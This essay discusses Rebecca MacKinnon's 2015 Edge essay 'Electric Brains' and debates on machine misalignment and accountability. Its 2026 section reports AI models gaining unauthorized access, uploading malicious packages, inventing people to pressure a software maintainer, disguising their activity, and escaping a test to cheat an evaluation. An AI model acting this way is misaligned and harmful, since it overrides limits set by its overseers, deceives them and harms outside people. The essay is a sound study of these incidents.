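# Rebecca MacKinnon's 2015 essay "Electric Brains" on thinking machines and power

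## The essay and the question it answered

Rebecca MacKinnon's *Electric Brains* (2015) is an essay of about 750 words on machines that think. MacKinnon, an American writer and campaigner for human rights on the internet, argues that the more powerful kind of machine thinking happens in networks of connected devices, and that such networks will magnify what is good and bad in people much as the internet already does. She ends by warning that nobody should count on a humane result just because the inventors mean well. Most of the text consists of questions, 22 in all, and she answers only the first two.

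### The Edge question

MacKinnon was replying to John Brockman, a literary agent and the editor of the website Edge.org, who asked a large circle of scientists, writers and artists one question a year. Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) collected 186 answers, with 131,500 words in total. The answers averaged about 700 words, and MacKinnon's was of ordinary length.

The series ran for twenty years. Edge's list of past questions goes back to 1998, when Brockman asked contributors what questions they were asking themselves. In Edge (2018) he announced that he had run out of questions and invited everyone to send in their last one. He traced the project to the artist James Lee Byars, who in November 1968 telephoned well-known thinkers live on Belgian television and asked each for a single question that mattered to them, preferably with no explanation. Brockman valued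 a new question more than a solution. An answer made mostly of questions was close to Edge's usual style, though it might look evasive elsewhere.

Brockman also wrote a preface for 2015, which is darker in mood than MacKinnon's essay. He begins with the philosophers' argument of the 1980s over whether computers can "really" think. He writes that this has led to a newer argument about how to deal with the forms of artificial intelligence (AI) that many people believe already exist. He then raises the possibility that these systems could reach "superintelligence" and pose "existential risks".

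The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined both "superintelligence" and "existential risk." In *Superintelligence*, his answer to an earlier Edge question, Bostrom (2009) used the word for a general intelligence that far outdoes the best human brains in every cognitive field that matters. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. One of his examples of such a risk is a superintelligent machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

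Brockman's remaining example is a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Hawking had said this in an interview a few weeks earlier, as the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported on 2 December 2014. He was answering a question about the new software he used to communicate, which included a basic form of AI. He feared a machine that could redesign itself ever faster while humans, limited by slow biological evolution, fell behind. In the same interview he also discussed the internet and quoted the head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ on how hard it is for internet companies to counter terrorism without sacrificing freedom and privacy. Brockman left these remarks out of the preface, although they are much closer to MacKinnon's subject.

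The rest of the preface concerns the machines' point of view. Brockman wonders whether AIs would expect civil rights, and what kind of government an AI would choose for people. MacKinnon reverses the second question and writes about what existing governments and companies will do with the machines. She mentions neither superintelligence nor human extinction.

MacKinnon doesn't mention any other contributor either, and she probably could not have. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who also sent in an answer, wrote on 26 January 2015 that "we" had not seen the other responses before submitting (Omohundro 2015, *Edge Essay*). That may not be true of all 186 contributors. In *Self-Aware AI*, the Swiss writer Rolf Dobelli (2015) credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with a point about relying too much on machines, which Dennett also made in his own Edge answer, though Dobelli could easily have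 known it from elsewhere. Nothing in "Electric Brains" reads as a rebuttal of another essay, so readers have to infer any disagreement between MacKinnon and the contributors who feared superintelligence by comparing the texts.

The essay also appeared in print in *What to Think About Machines That Think*, the book that Brockman made from the answers. Kirkus Reviews gives the book's publication date as 6 October 2015. The table of contents on the e-book library Perlego includes "Electric Brains" among the same number of essays, 186. It comes straight after Kurt Gray's "Killer Thinking Machines Keep Our Conscience Clean" and Bruce Schneier's "When Thinking Machines Break the Law". Judging by those titles, Brockman took it for an essay about responsibility.

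Few people seem to have singled out the essay at the time. *El Mundo*, *La Nación* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* each printed a selection of the answers in January 2015, but none included MacKinnon's. Maria Popova, reviewing the book in The Marginalian's *What to Think About Machines That Think*, quoted eleven other contributors but not MacKinnon. The size of the collection must have contributed to this. Haggstrom (2015), another reviewer, admitted reading only a minority of the pieces, mostly by writers whose views he already knew.

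### The author

MacKinnon came to the subject from journalism and human rights work. According to Edge's *Rebecca Mackinnon*, she speaks fluent Mandarin, has lived in China on and off since childhood, and ran CNN's Beijing bureau from 1998 to 2001 and then its Tokyo bureau. The Berkman Klein Center's *Rebecca MacKinnon* covers her later career. She and Ethan Zuckerman founded Global Voices, an international network of citizen journalists, in 2004. Her book *Consent of the Networked*, about the struggle over freedom on the internet, came out in 2012. In 2013 she founded Ranking Digital Rights, which evaluates technology companies on their respect for users' rights, and she was still directing it when she wrote "Electric Brains". From 2021 to 2025 she led public policy advocacy at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. She now works on the future of freedom and democracy in the age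 of AI.

MacKinnon made no claim to technical authority. In *Thinking about machines that think*, a post of 20 January 2015 on her book's website, she counts herself among the many contributors "who are not considered to be professional 'artificial intelligence' experts". The post describes her Edge answer as an extension of questions from *Consent of the Networked*. This background explains much about the essay, which uses the word "Internet" seven times and never uses the phrase "artificial intelligence". MacKinnon forecasts no particular capability and gives no dates. She reasons about thinking machines from her experience of the Internet, an earlier technology that many people had expected to set the world free.

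### The argument in order

The title is a literal translation of *diannao*, the everyday Chinese word for a computer. MacKinnon uses it to introduce her first question, how such "electric brains" think today. She answers that individually they think "still primitively by human standards", but together they think powerfully enough. Connected devices exchange information, arrive at "understandings" (the quotation marks are hers) and make decisions. Machines in several places can fetch data, analyse it and reach a decision that leads one machine in a particular place to do something to or for a person.

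MacKinnon gives no example, but a declined bank card would fit. The shop's terminal sends off the details of a purchase. The bank's computers look up the customer's past spending, a fraud-detection program somewhere else rates the purchase as suspicious, and the terminal declines the card. None of these machines does anything very clever, and it would be hard to say which of them made the decision, but together they have decided something about a particular person. On MacKinnon's account, it is this network of electric brains that thinks, and the rest of her questions are about the network.

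She then considers whether a network could be conscious. She suggests that individual machines may never think in a way that resembles human consciousness, but that very large networks of "non-human things" might some day reach a "pseudo-Jungian 'collective consciousness'". ("Pseudo" is apt because Carl Jung, the Swiss psychiatrist, wrote of a collective *un*conscious, a layer of the mind that all people inherit.) She thinks a mixture is more likely, in which machine networks will add to the kind of shared mental life that human societies already have and become entangled with it. Nothing later in the essay depends on whether the machines have any inner experience, since a network can refuse a customer or watch a dissident without it.

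MacKinnon asks whether smarter networks will be good or bad and answers, "Both. Neither." Her reason is that the internet magnifies what is already in people, from the charitable to the criminal, and does not improve them. The answer therefore depends on what one thinks people are like. Smarter networks, she says, will add "another dimension" to what the internet already does. She asserts this without arguing for it, and the two parts of her answer are harder to reconcile than they first appear. "Both" makes sense because magnifying a mixture of good and bad gives mixed results. "Neither" presumably means that the technology has no moral direction of its own.

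MacKinnon then turns to responsibility. Computer scientists already speak of "attribution problems", the difficulty of finding out who is behind an act carried out over a network, such as a cyber-attack on a government facility or a large company. She expects these problems to quickly get harder.

MacKinnon then turns to questions she carries over from the internet. Who gets to shape the technology that people depend on for their economic, social, political and religious lives? Who is responsible when somebody's rights are violated through it? And who can hold whom to account? The violations she lists include censorship, surveillance, incitement to violence and "data-driven discrimination", meaning unequal treatment that results from processing personal data. These were already issues in 2015 without thinking machines, and MacKinnon argues that a smarter "cloud" (computing spread over many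 remote machines) will not make them go away.

Most of the remaining text consists of questions that MacKinnon labels as new. Some are so broad that they do little more than name a topic, such as how art, politics and war will work. Others are specific enough to act on. She asks whether governments and companies could hand censorship and surveillance over to non-human networks and so escape responsibility for them. In brackets she adds, "How convenient for our government and business leaders", the essay's one openly sarcastic line. She comes closest to proposing a remedy when she asks whether engineers could instead build the networks so that certain actions require a person's direct involvement or sign-off.

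She also asks whether smart networks will deepen global inequality, and whether they will sharpen ideological and religious conflicts unless people work to prevent it. She worries about the "digital divide", the gap between people who can use digital technology and people who can't, and asks what should be done early to keep it from acquiring a new dimension. She asks whether the network will be open, so that an innovator anywhere could plug in something new without permission, or closed, with certain companies or governments deciding who and what may connect, and at what price. MacKinnon allows that the world may end up with some of each. Finally, she asks whether smarter networks will weaken nation states further, strengthen them in new ways, or help them evolve and survive, but she doesn't say which she expects.

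In the closing paragraph, MacKinnon moves from questions to a claim. "We cannot assume good or humane outcomes", she writes, merely because the people who invent a technology seem to mean well and to value freedom and democracy. That assumption served the internet badly, and she sees no reason to expect it to serve later technologies better.

### "Controlled by"

MacKinnon never writes that the danger lies in who controls the machines rather than in the machines themselves, but a reader could infer it from a fair amount of the essay. The questions she carries over from the internet all begin with "who", and her sarcastic remark is aimed at leaders who would like to have a machine to blame. The gatekeepers in her picture of a closed network are companies and governments, and her final warning is about trusting inventors. Her amplification claim also supports this reading, because if a network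 only magnifies human nature, any harm it does must have started with people.

One aside is evidence against this reading. MacKinnon asks whether rival networks might block one another's connections, and describes them as "created by and connected closely to" rival cultures, commercial alliances, religions or polities. She adds mid-sentence, "note I don't say 'controlled by'", but doesn't explain why. She may have meant that a network could escape its makers' control or, more mildly, that a culture or religion is too loosely organized to control a network the way a company controls a product. Both readings are possible, though the question that follows, whether the networks "might fight each other", better fits the idea of machines acting on their own.

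Other phrases also suggest this. The networks in the essay "make decisions". The inventors in the last paragraph "set the process in motion", which people usually say of something that then runs by itself. Asking for human sign-off would also make little sense if machines could be relied on to wait for a human anyway.

MacKinnon wants people to answer for what these networks do, but she doesn't assume that the same people control them, so the slogan is too strong. Her position is more awkward than the slogan because control is usually much of the reason for holding somebody responsible. She leaves open what should happen when the people responsible for a network don't control it.

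## Whether the danger lies in machines or in the people behind them

MacKinnon's argument takes four premises to state:

1. The internet magnifies human nature and does not improve it.
2. Human nature is a mixture of good and bad.
3. Networks of thinking machines will add another layer of the same kind.
4. The good intentions of the people who built the internet did not secure good outcomes.

If all four hold, the outcome seems to depend on who shapes the machines and who holds those people to account. MacKinnon leaves the reader to draw that conclusion.

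The premises don't quite establish MacKinnon's conclusion. The first three imply only that smarter networks will bring more good and more harm, and the fourth removes one reason to expect the good to outweigh the harm. MacKinnon also has to assume that how people build and run a network changes its effects on everyone else. That assumption is plausible, but it is in tension with premise 1.

### What the internet amplifies

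Premise 1, the amplification claim, isn't literally true, because networks amplify some things more than others. If they amplified everything equally, it would hardly matter who owned them. But somebody decides what appears at the top of a feed and how easily a stranger can forward it, and a company that depends on advertising has its own reasons for preferring some kinds of behaviour to others. A network can therefore bring out a different side of its users even if the users themselves haven't changed.

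In *A Crisis of Control*, another answer to Edge's 2015 question, the technology writer Nicholas Carr recalls recent hints that social networks were secretly running psychological tests on their members by manipulating their feeds. Such tests would be pointless if the selection of posts had no effect on people. In *Human Responsibility For Machines That Think*, also from 2015, the political scientist Margaret Levi expects competition between programs to produce echo chambers more often than it prevents them. She is responding to the idea that such competition lets people choose for themselves what to learn. Echo chambers can form without anyone intending them, so asking who shaped them may not identify anyone.

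This objection weakens the premise but supports the conclusion, because ownership and design matter more if networks select what they magnify. MacKinnon could accept the correction with little change to her argument, since she writes only that the internet magnifies "many aspects of human nature", and one of her six verbs for what it does is "concentrates".

Premise 2 is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle much, because a mostly good mixture can still give bad results if the network helps the bad part more. For example, a mailing program lets a fraudster reach a million people in an afternoon, but sitting with a sick neighbour still takes as long as it did before.

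The psychologist Steven Pinker is less worried about bad people with powerful machines. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he grants that somebody could release a battalion of robots to commit mass murder, but he thinks it very improbable, since this person would need technical brilliance, a team of loyal and competent conspirators, and a good deal of luck. His argument seems right about such a plot, but it has much less force against the abuses on MacKinnon's list. A ministry that wants censorship or surveillance doesn't need a secret conspiracy, because it can order the equipment from a supplier.

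### Goals that nobody chose

Other Edge contributors give the most reason to doubt premise 3. Smarter networks will be more of the same only if the machines keep transmitting human purposes, and they might not. A machine that pursues something other than what its makers or users intended is usually called misaligned.

Carr cites the well-documented case of the trading firm Knight Capital, which switched on a new program for buying and selling shares on 1 August 2012. The program had a bug that Knight's programmers took forty-five minutes to find and fix. By then it had made more than four million deals, with $7 billion in mistaken trades, and had nearly bankrupted the firm. Nobody at Knight wanted those trades, so it is hard to name the human trait, good or bad, that the program was magnifying.

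The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the general problem in his answer to Edge. In the standard modern view, a machine makes decisions by maximizing expected utility. It has a model of the world, which gives the probability P(*o* | *a*) that an action *a* will lead to an outcome *o*. It also has a utility function U(*o*), a score for how desirable each outcome is. The machine picks the action with the highest value of

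EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. Researchers have worked hard on the model and on the search for the best action. They have mostly treated U as something that arrives from outside. A machine can therefore get much better at maximizing while the thing it maximizes stays foolish. Russell uses the well-known case of a machine whose only goal is to have as many paper clips as possible. It may invent incredible technologies on the way to turning all the matter it can reach into paper clips.

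Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, describes developers who show a learning machine examples of happy, smiling humans and label them as valuable. (Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which studies the risks of AI smarter than people.) At first the machine makes people smile, so the method appears to work. Once it is clever enough, it fills the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky concludes that "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted". That description also fits Knight Capital, even though Carr begins his own answer by assuring readers that machines will keep doing their programmers' bidding.

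In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, Steve Omohundro (2015) argues that machines with very different goals would behave in some of the same ways. A machine can reach most goals more easily if nobody can switch it off and if it has more computing power, more copies of itself and more money. He calls these subgoals "rational drives" and expects machines to pursue them in harmful ways unless designers carefully build in human values.

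Pinker and S. Abbas Raza, the founding editor of the website 3 Quarks Daily, both think people overstate such dangers. In *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, Raza (2015) argues that only a long process of Darwinian evolution could give a machine purposes of its own. Without it, he says, an AI will have whatever values people choose for it, and even robot soldiers will just carry out their creators' intentions. Pinker thinks people who imagine machines taking over are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

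Pinker's main premise, which Yudkowsky shares, is that being intelligent is separate from having any particular goal. Pinker infers that a brilliant machine need not want to dominate anybody, and Yudkowsky that it need not want anything people would call good. Both inferences are sound, so the dispute must be about other questions. One is whether a machine with no taste for power would still seek it as a means to other goals, as Omohundro expects. Another is whether people can get the values they have chosen into the machine. Raza writes as if this were the easy step, while Yudkowsky considers it extremely unsolved. The pace of progress is also part of the dispute, and Pinker expected it to be slow, with people correcting the machines at every stage.

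Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, is furthest from MacKinnon. He thinks the chance of a good outcome depends mainly on how hard it is to control a superintelligence, though human effort "will have some effect on the odds". If so, the biggest factor is a technical fact that no owner or regulator can choose. MacKinnon, however, is not writing about superintelligence.

### One censor, four outcomes

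Suppose a company that runs a large discussion site installs a machine to delete posts. A well-meaning owner might want to remove calls to violence, while an ill-meaning one might want to remove criticism of the government, which has promised the company a contract. In either case the machine may not do what the owner intends, so the owner's motives and the machine's reliability are separate worries.

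| | The machine does what the owner intends | The machine does something else |
|---|---|---|
| The owner means well | Calls to violence disappear and other posts stay up. | The machine deletes anything that mentions violence, including witnesses' reports of a massacre. |
| The owner means ill | Criticism of the government disappears, and few people notice. | The machine deletes jokes and the government's own announcements, while the critics learn to get round it. |

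Russell and Yudkowsky worry about machines that don't do what their owners intend, and Yudkowsky thinks that if such a machine were powerful enough, it would hardly matter whether its owner was good or bad. Levi asks which masters the machines will serve, which is mostly a worry about an obedient machine with a bad owner. Raza also sees a danger there, but no greater than the danger from other weapons. Carr worries about both flaws in a program and the deliberate aims of programmers, so his concern covers both the massacre reports and the vanished criticism. Pinker thinks people have more pressing worries than the catastrophic forms of these dangers.

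MacKinnon's questions about censorship and surveillance mostly concern machines that obey bad owners. But she also has reason to be uneasy about a working machine with a well-meaning owner. The owner might sell the company, or a new government might put pressure on it. Omohundro, who shares both worries, warns that people could redeploy a beneficial system with harmful goals. Software that deletes calls to violence could also delete criticism if somebody changed its list of targets.

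The example also shows why fixing misalignment wouldn't resolve MacKinnon's concern. A more reliable machine would leave the witnesses' reports up, but it would also be more effective at censorship. Accountability is limited too, because a court can give an owner strong reasons to want a well-behaved machine but can't tell the engineers how to build one.

The table assumes that the owner has a clear intention, but large organizations often don't. Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, points out that people have long been building "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions" in the form of governments and corporations. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), a selection from the answers, includes his further point that these bodies were supposed to serve the common good but have developed goals of their own. On this view, a company that pursues growth in ways that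 harm its users already has something like an alignment problem. MacKinnon's powerful institutions and Yudkowsky's wayward machines may therefore not be entirely different kinds of threat.

### How far one failure generalizes

Premise 4 rests on a single case, the internet. If its builders meant well and the results were still bad, that case is enough to show that good intentions don't guarantee good results and that nobody should assume they do. But MacKinnon also predicts that such assumptions "won't work any better for whatever comes next", and one case can't support that prediction.

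Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, mentions some cases on the other side in an answer that MIRI excerpts. People feared catastrophic side effects from recombinant DNA, synthetic viruses and nanotechnology, and Tallinn writes that sober analysis usually prevailed and led to treaties and protocols. If he is right, MacKinnon is too gloomy about later technologies. But his examples give little reason to trust inventors, because treaties and protocols exist so that people don't have to rely on that trust.

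Premise 4 is just as useful to people who fear misalignment. Yudkowsky writes that it won't matter much whether nice or bad people build advanced AI first if "even the nice people don't know how to make nice AIs". He and MacKinnon agree that good intentions are not enough, but they differ over what else is needed. But MacKinnon doesn't explain why good intentions failed for the internet. Perhaps its builders lost control of it to governments and companies with other aims, or perhaps they couldn't foresee what it would do. The first explanation calls for political remedies and the second at least partly for technical ones.

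### The security tests of 2026

In 2015 the dispute about premise 3 rested largely on thought experiments. By the summer of 2026 there were real incidents to argue about, which came from organizations testing AI models for dangerous skills.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Each model was doing an exercise that required it to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and nobody intervened between actions, whereas Pinker expected constant human correction.

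The case that most concerned Anthropic involved the model Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic's researchers then reran the model from points in the record, changing the evidence it saw. When they made the surroundings look more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes this behavior to "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it withdrew that description in September. A company has an interest in judging its own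 product mildly, so a revision to a harsher judgment deserves some weight.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. The internet access was deliberate this time, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In 10 runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

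Running different models through the same test helps show how much the model matters. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 combined runs. The comparison is rough, because AISI had made mistakes in the instructions for some of the runs. But Anthropic also found a large gap when it built a simulated version of its own failed exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models. Such differences between models given the same test suggest that machines do more than pass on the intentions of the people behind them.

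A simple mistake about the surroundings cannot explain everything either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical study of the AISI incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed the model in replicas of the original test. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

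The opposite experiment keeps the model and changes what people tell it. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. The people who wrote the exercise hadn't said which systems were off limits. When Anthropic's researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

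Other human decisions mattered. Both organizations ran the models without the filters that normally block cyber-attacks, as is common in such tests. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and it admits that it was slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. Some of its prompts misled the agent into treating the task as unsolvable within the rules. This can't fully explain the agent's behavior, because it also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the internet had been closed off as planned.

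These incidents are like the case of the well-meaning owner whose machine does something the owner didn't intend. The testers had no ill will toward the maintainer for a machine to amplify. They were careless in places, and one could count carelessness as part of human nature, but then the amplification claim would fit every accident and have no predictive value. Premise 3 needs at least an exception for machines that harm people in ways nobody intended.

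The exception is narrower than the one Yudkowsky describes. The models in these tests pursued the goal people had given them and chose only the means. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases. Even so, Mythos 5 at one point wanted an email account, found that signing up required a phone number, and went looking for cryptocurrency to buy one. This is a small instance of what Omohundro predicted, that a machine would seek money because it was useful for an unrelated task.

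### Who decides what counts as a risk

Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, object to how people discuss such incidents. They argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026) that much of the debate treats risk as an objective property of AI models, when in their view it is "the result of human choices about what to name, measure, and address".

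Their clearest example is a third incident, at OpenAI. The company disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation. Reuters reported on a "rogue" agent and the BBC on "out-of-control AI". Independent investigators excluded governance from their scope but still described several human design decisions that had contributed. OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May. Readers who know only about a rogue agent are unlikely to ask what that team did next.

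Domino and Weedon see the same pattern in a dispute of June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. People argued about what the models could do and how easily somebody could get past their safeguards, but gave less attention to the fact that the government had given no clear process or standard of evidence for its order. Domino and Weedon think that treating the risk as a property of the model makes managing it a job for the laboratories and their technical experts, and pushes questions about people's rights to the margins.

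This criticism fits the headlines better than it fits the testers' own reports. UK AISI lists its own decisions among the causes of its incident. TechSpot reports that Anthropic blamed a "failure of operational security" as well as models that are not "perfectly aligned". Still, Anthropic devotes most of its September assessment to the models' conduct. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also focuses on the model, although it says that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves.

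Domino and Weedon's argument doesn't invalidate the findings about the models. People decided to count unsanctioned actions, but the results depended on what the models did, and Mythos 5 would have pressured the maintainer whatever people called its behavior. Their argument is stronger on the question of what the maintainer is owed, and by whom. Those who might owe the maintainer something include the company that trained the model and the institute that connected it to the internet, and diagnosing the model as misaligned doesn't settle which of them does.

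## Who is responsible, who must approve and who may connect

To settle who owes what to a person harmed by a machine, we have to treat attribution, responsibility and accountability as separate questions. MacKinnon describes attribution as "identifying who is truly responsible", and then asks about responsibility and accountability as if they were the same question.

Attribution means finding out who or what caused an event. Responsibility concerns who deserves blame for the event or has to pay for the damage. Accountability means one party can demand an explanation from another and impose consequences. Investigators might trace a cyber-attack to a named officer in a foreign army, which settles the attribution and leaves little doubt about who is to blame. But if the officer's government refuses to hand him or her over or explain itself, there is still no accountability.

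### A protest mistaken for a virus

In October 2020 Nigerians protested to demand the end of the Special Anti-Robbery Squad, or SARS, a police unit notorious for corruption and abuse. The army responded with violence, and people posted photographs and videos of the killings, usually with the hashtag #EndSARS. Biddle and Zhang report in *Moving fast and breaking us all* that Instagram, which belongs to Facebook, then began labelling such posts "false" and showing them to fewer people.

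Tomiwa Ilori, a scholar at the University of Pretoria, asked Facebook what had happened. An employee explained that somebody had debunked a post containing a doctored image about the SARS virus, and that the company's systems had then begun "fanning out to auto-match to other images". The matching caught some #EndSARS posts by mistake.

If the company's reply is true, it settles the attribution, but responsibility is harder to assign. People at Instagram decided that software could extend a verdict on one image to other images and act before anyone had looked at them, though nobody there decided to suppress evidence against the Nigerian army. Ilori wrote afterwards that social media companies can't "wish away their responsibility to protect human rights". He seems right, but the company is responsible for a careless process rather than for censoring a protest, and most people would judge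 those very differently.

There was hardly any accountability. Ilori got an explanation because an employee chose to give one, and the protesters had no way to require it. Biddle and Zhang mention no penalty or compensation, and they can't say how many posts the error affected.

They also describe the opposite failure. In the same month, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Congress that the company had stopped recommending political groups to its users. Reporters at The Markup later found that it hadn't, and a Facebook employee told them that staff were "investigating why". Congress could demand an answer and got one, but the company evidently didn't know what its own software was doing. Accountability achieves little if the party giving the explanation hasn't solved the attribution problem.

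### Delegation as an excuse

MacKinnon asks whether people could delegate censorship to machines "so that humans can avoid taking responsibility". The Nigerian case suggests that people can blame the machine even when nobody planned to. A government that wanted such posts gone could buy a matching system known to match too much and apologize for each error, and outsiders couldn't tell this from an accident.

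Good records would help to tell them apart. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that regulators should rely on logs made as an AI agent acts rather than on the agent's later account of its reasons, which the paper calls a "post-hoc mirage". It also recommends strict liability, under which a firm must pay for harm even if nobody proves it was at fault. The firm then couldn't avoid liability by arguing that its software acted autonomously. Strict liability would suit a wrongly frozen bank account better than a wrongly labelled post, because a court can put a figure on the account holder's loss. A platform that had to pay for every mistaken label might also stop labelling real falsehoods.

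The same paper warns that describing agents as things that "decide" lets accountability shift to a subject that doesn't exist. MacKinnon writes that networks "make decisions", so her own wording makes the excuse she mocks slightly easier to use.

### Punishing a machine

In *When Thinking Machines Break The Law* (2015), another answer to the Edge question, the security expert Bruce Schneier starts with an art project. Two Swiss artists wrote a program that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on a random item from an anonymous online black market. Most purchases were harmless, such as fake designer jeans, but the program also bought ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport.

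The law traditionally treats a machine as a tool and blames whoever controls it. Schneier expects the link between machine and controller to weaken as machines become more autonomous. He imagines a military drone that accidentally kills a crowd of civilians. The blame might lie with the officer who keyed in the mission, the programmers whose software misidentified the crowd, or those who wrote the software that decided to fire. Some of the programmers may not have known that the military was using their work, and the drone may have modified its software since they wrote it.

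Schneier then notes that criminal law works mostly by punishing offenders after the event to deter others. But a machine feels no shame, and it is unclear what it would mean to fine or imprison one. He thinks threatening to destroy a machine would have an effect only if somebody had programmed it to preserve itself. Omohundro would disagree, since he expects machines with almost any goal to resist being shut down. Schneier concludes that lawbreaking machines "will break our legal system".

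That seems too strong. A court doesn't need to punish the machine if it can punish an owner who could have prevented the harm. The shopping program is an easy case, because the artists chose the market, supplied the money and left the rest to chance, so they could expect it to buy something illegal sooner or later. Schneier's argument has more force where many people each contributed a little, as with the drone, or where the owner has no money or lives out of the court's reach. Neither was true of Instagram, whose owner, Facebook, was rich and easy to find. A fine would have made sense, but the protesters had no way to get one imposed.

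### What an approval is worth

MacKinnon suggests stepping in earlier, by requiring human approval for certain actions. This works only if the machine cannot proceed without approval and the approver has the authority to refuse, with enough time and information to know when to do so. An organization can easily install an approval button without meeting these conditions.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a software agent that services loans and proposes to freeze borrowers' accounts. One reviewer handles 300 proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. The review also comes too late, because the error occurred earlier, when the agent based its plan on a characteristic it had inferred. Using Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase, the paper calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", someone whose role is to take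 the blame for the system's failures without the power to prevent them.

The paper argues that this transfer of blame has no legal basis. Under European and Indian data-protection law, accountability stays with the organization in charge of the data and "does not move" when a reviewer approves something. The 300 approvals are evidence that the company designed its oversight badly. MacKinnon asks about avoiding responsibility, and if the paper is right, companies can't lawfully do so by blaming a machine or a junior employee.

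Human approval might have helped in Nigeria, depending on the reviewer. Someone who followed Nigerian politics could have quickly recognised that "SARS" meant a police squad, not a virus, but someone elsewhere, with a long queue of images and a note about "SARS", might well have approved the label.

### The European duty and its delay

The European Union's AI Act contains a weaker version of the idea. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including those for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and those in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

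Most of this gives people a power to intervene, and the system may act before they use it. The article requires approval before action only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. MacKinnon's worry about surveillance is most pressing in these settings.

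*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers, the companies that supply these systems, and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The loan example fits this criticism, because a provider can warn the reviewer about automation bias, but the reviewer will still have 300 proposals to get through.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026 but does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units. Providers and deployers of systems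 that public authorities use have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The same regulation did more for accountability in the strict sense. It lets the EU's AI Office demand information, inspect companies and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on those that don't cooperate. The office also gets sole supervision of AI systems built into the largest online platforms, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Ilori had no such backing in 2020. But the office enforces only the Act, which doesn't list labelling posts as a high-risk use, and the office doesn't serve protesters in Lagos.

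### Approval in war

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems, where a worthless approval could get people killed. In Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, more than 130 organizations, including Amnesty International, call on companies and states to keep AI out of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. They published the statement on 15 June 2026 and updated it on 23 June, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*.

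The signatories argue that the opacity of these tools could make it impossible to assign moral or legal responsibility for errors. They add that human review at such speed risks becoming a rubber stamp, and cite reports that the US and Israel struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran within 48 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, slightly faster than the loan reviewer's pace. The comparison proves little, since many officers presumably worked at once and may have picked some targets long before the strikes. The signatories concede that much about AI's role remains unclear.

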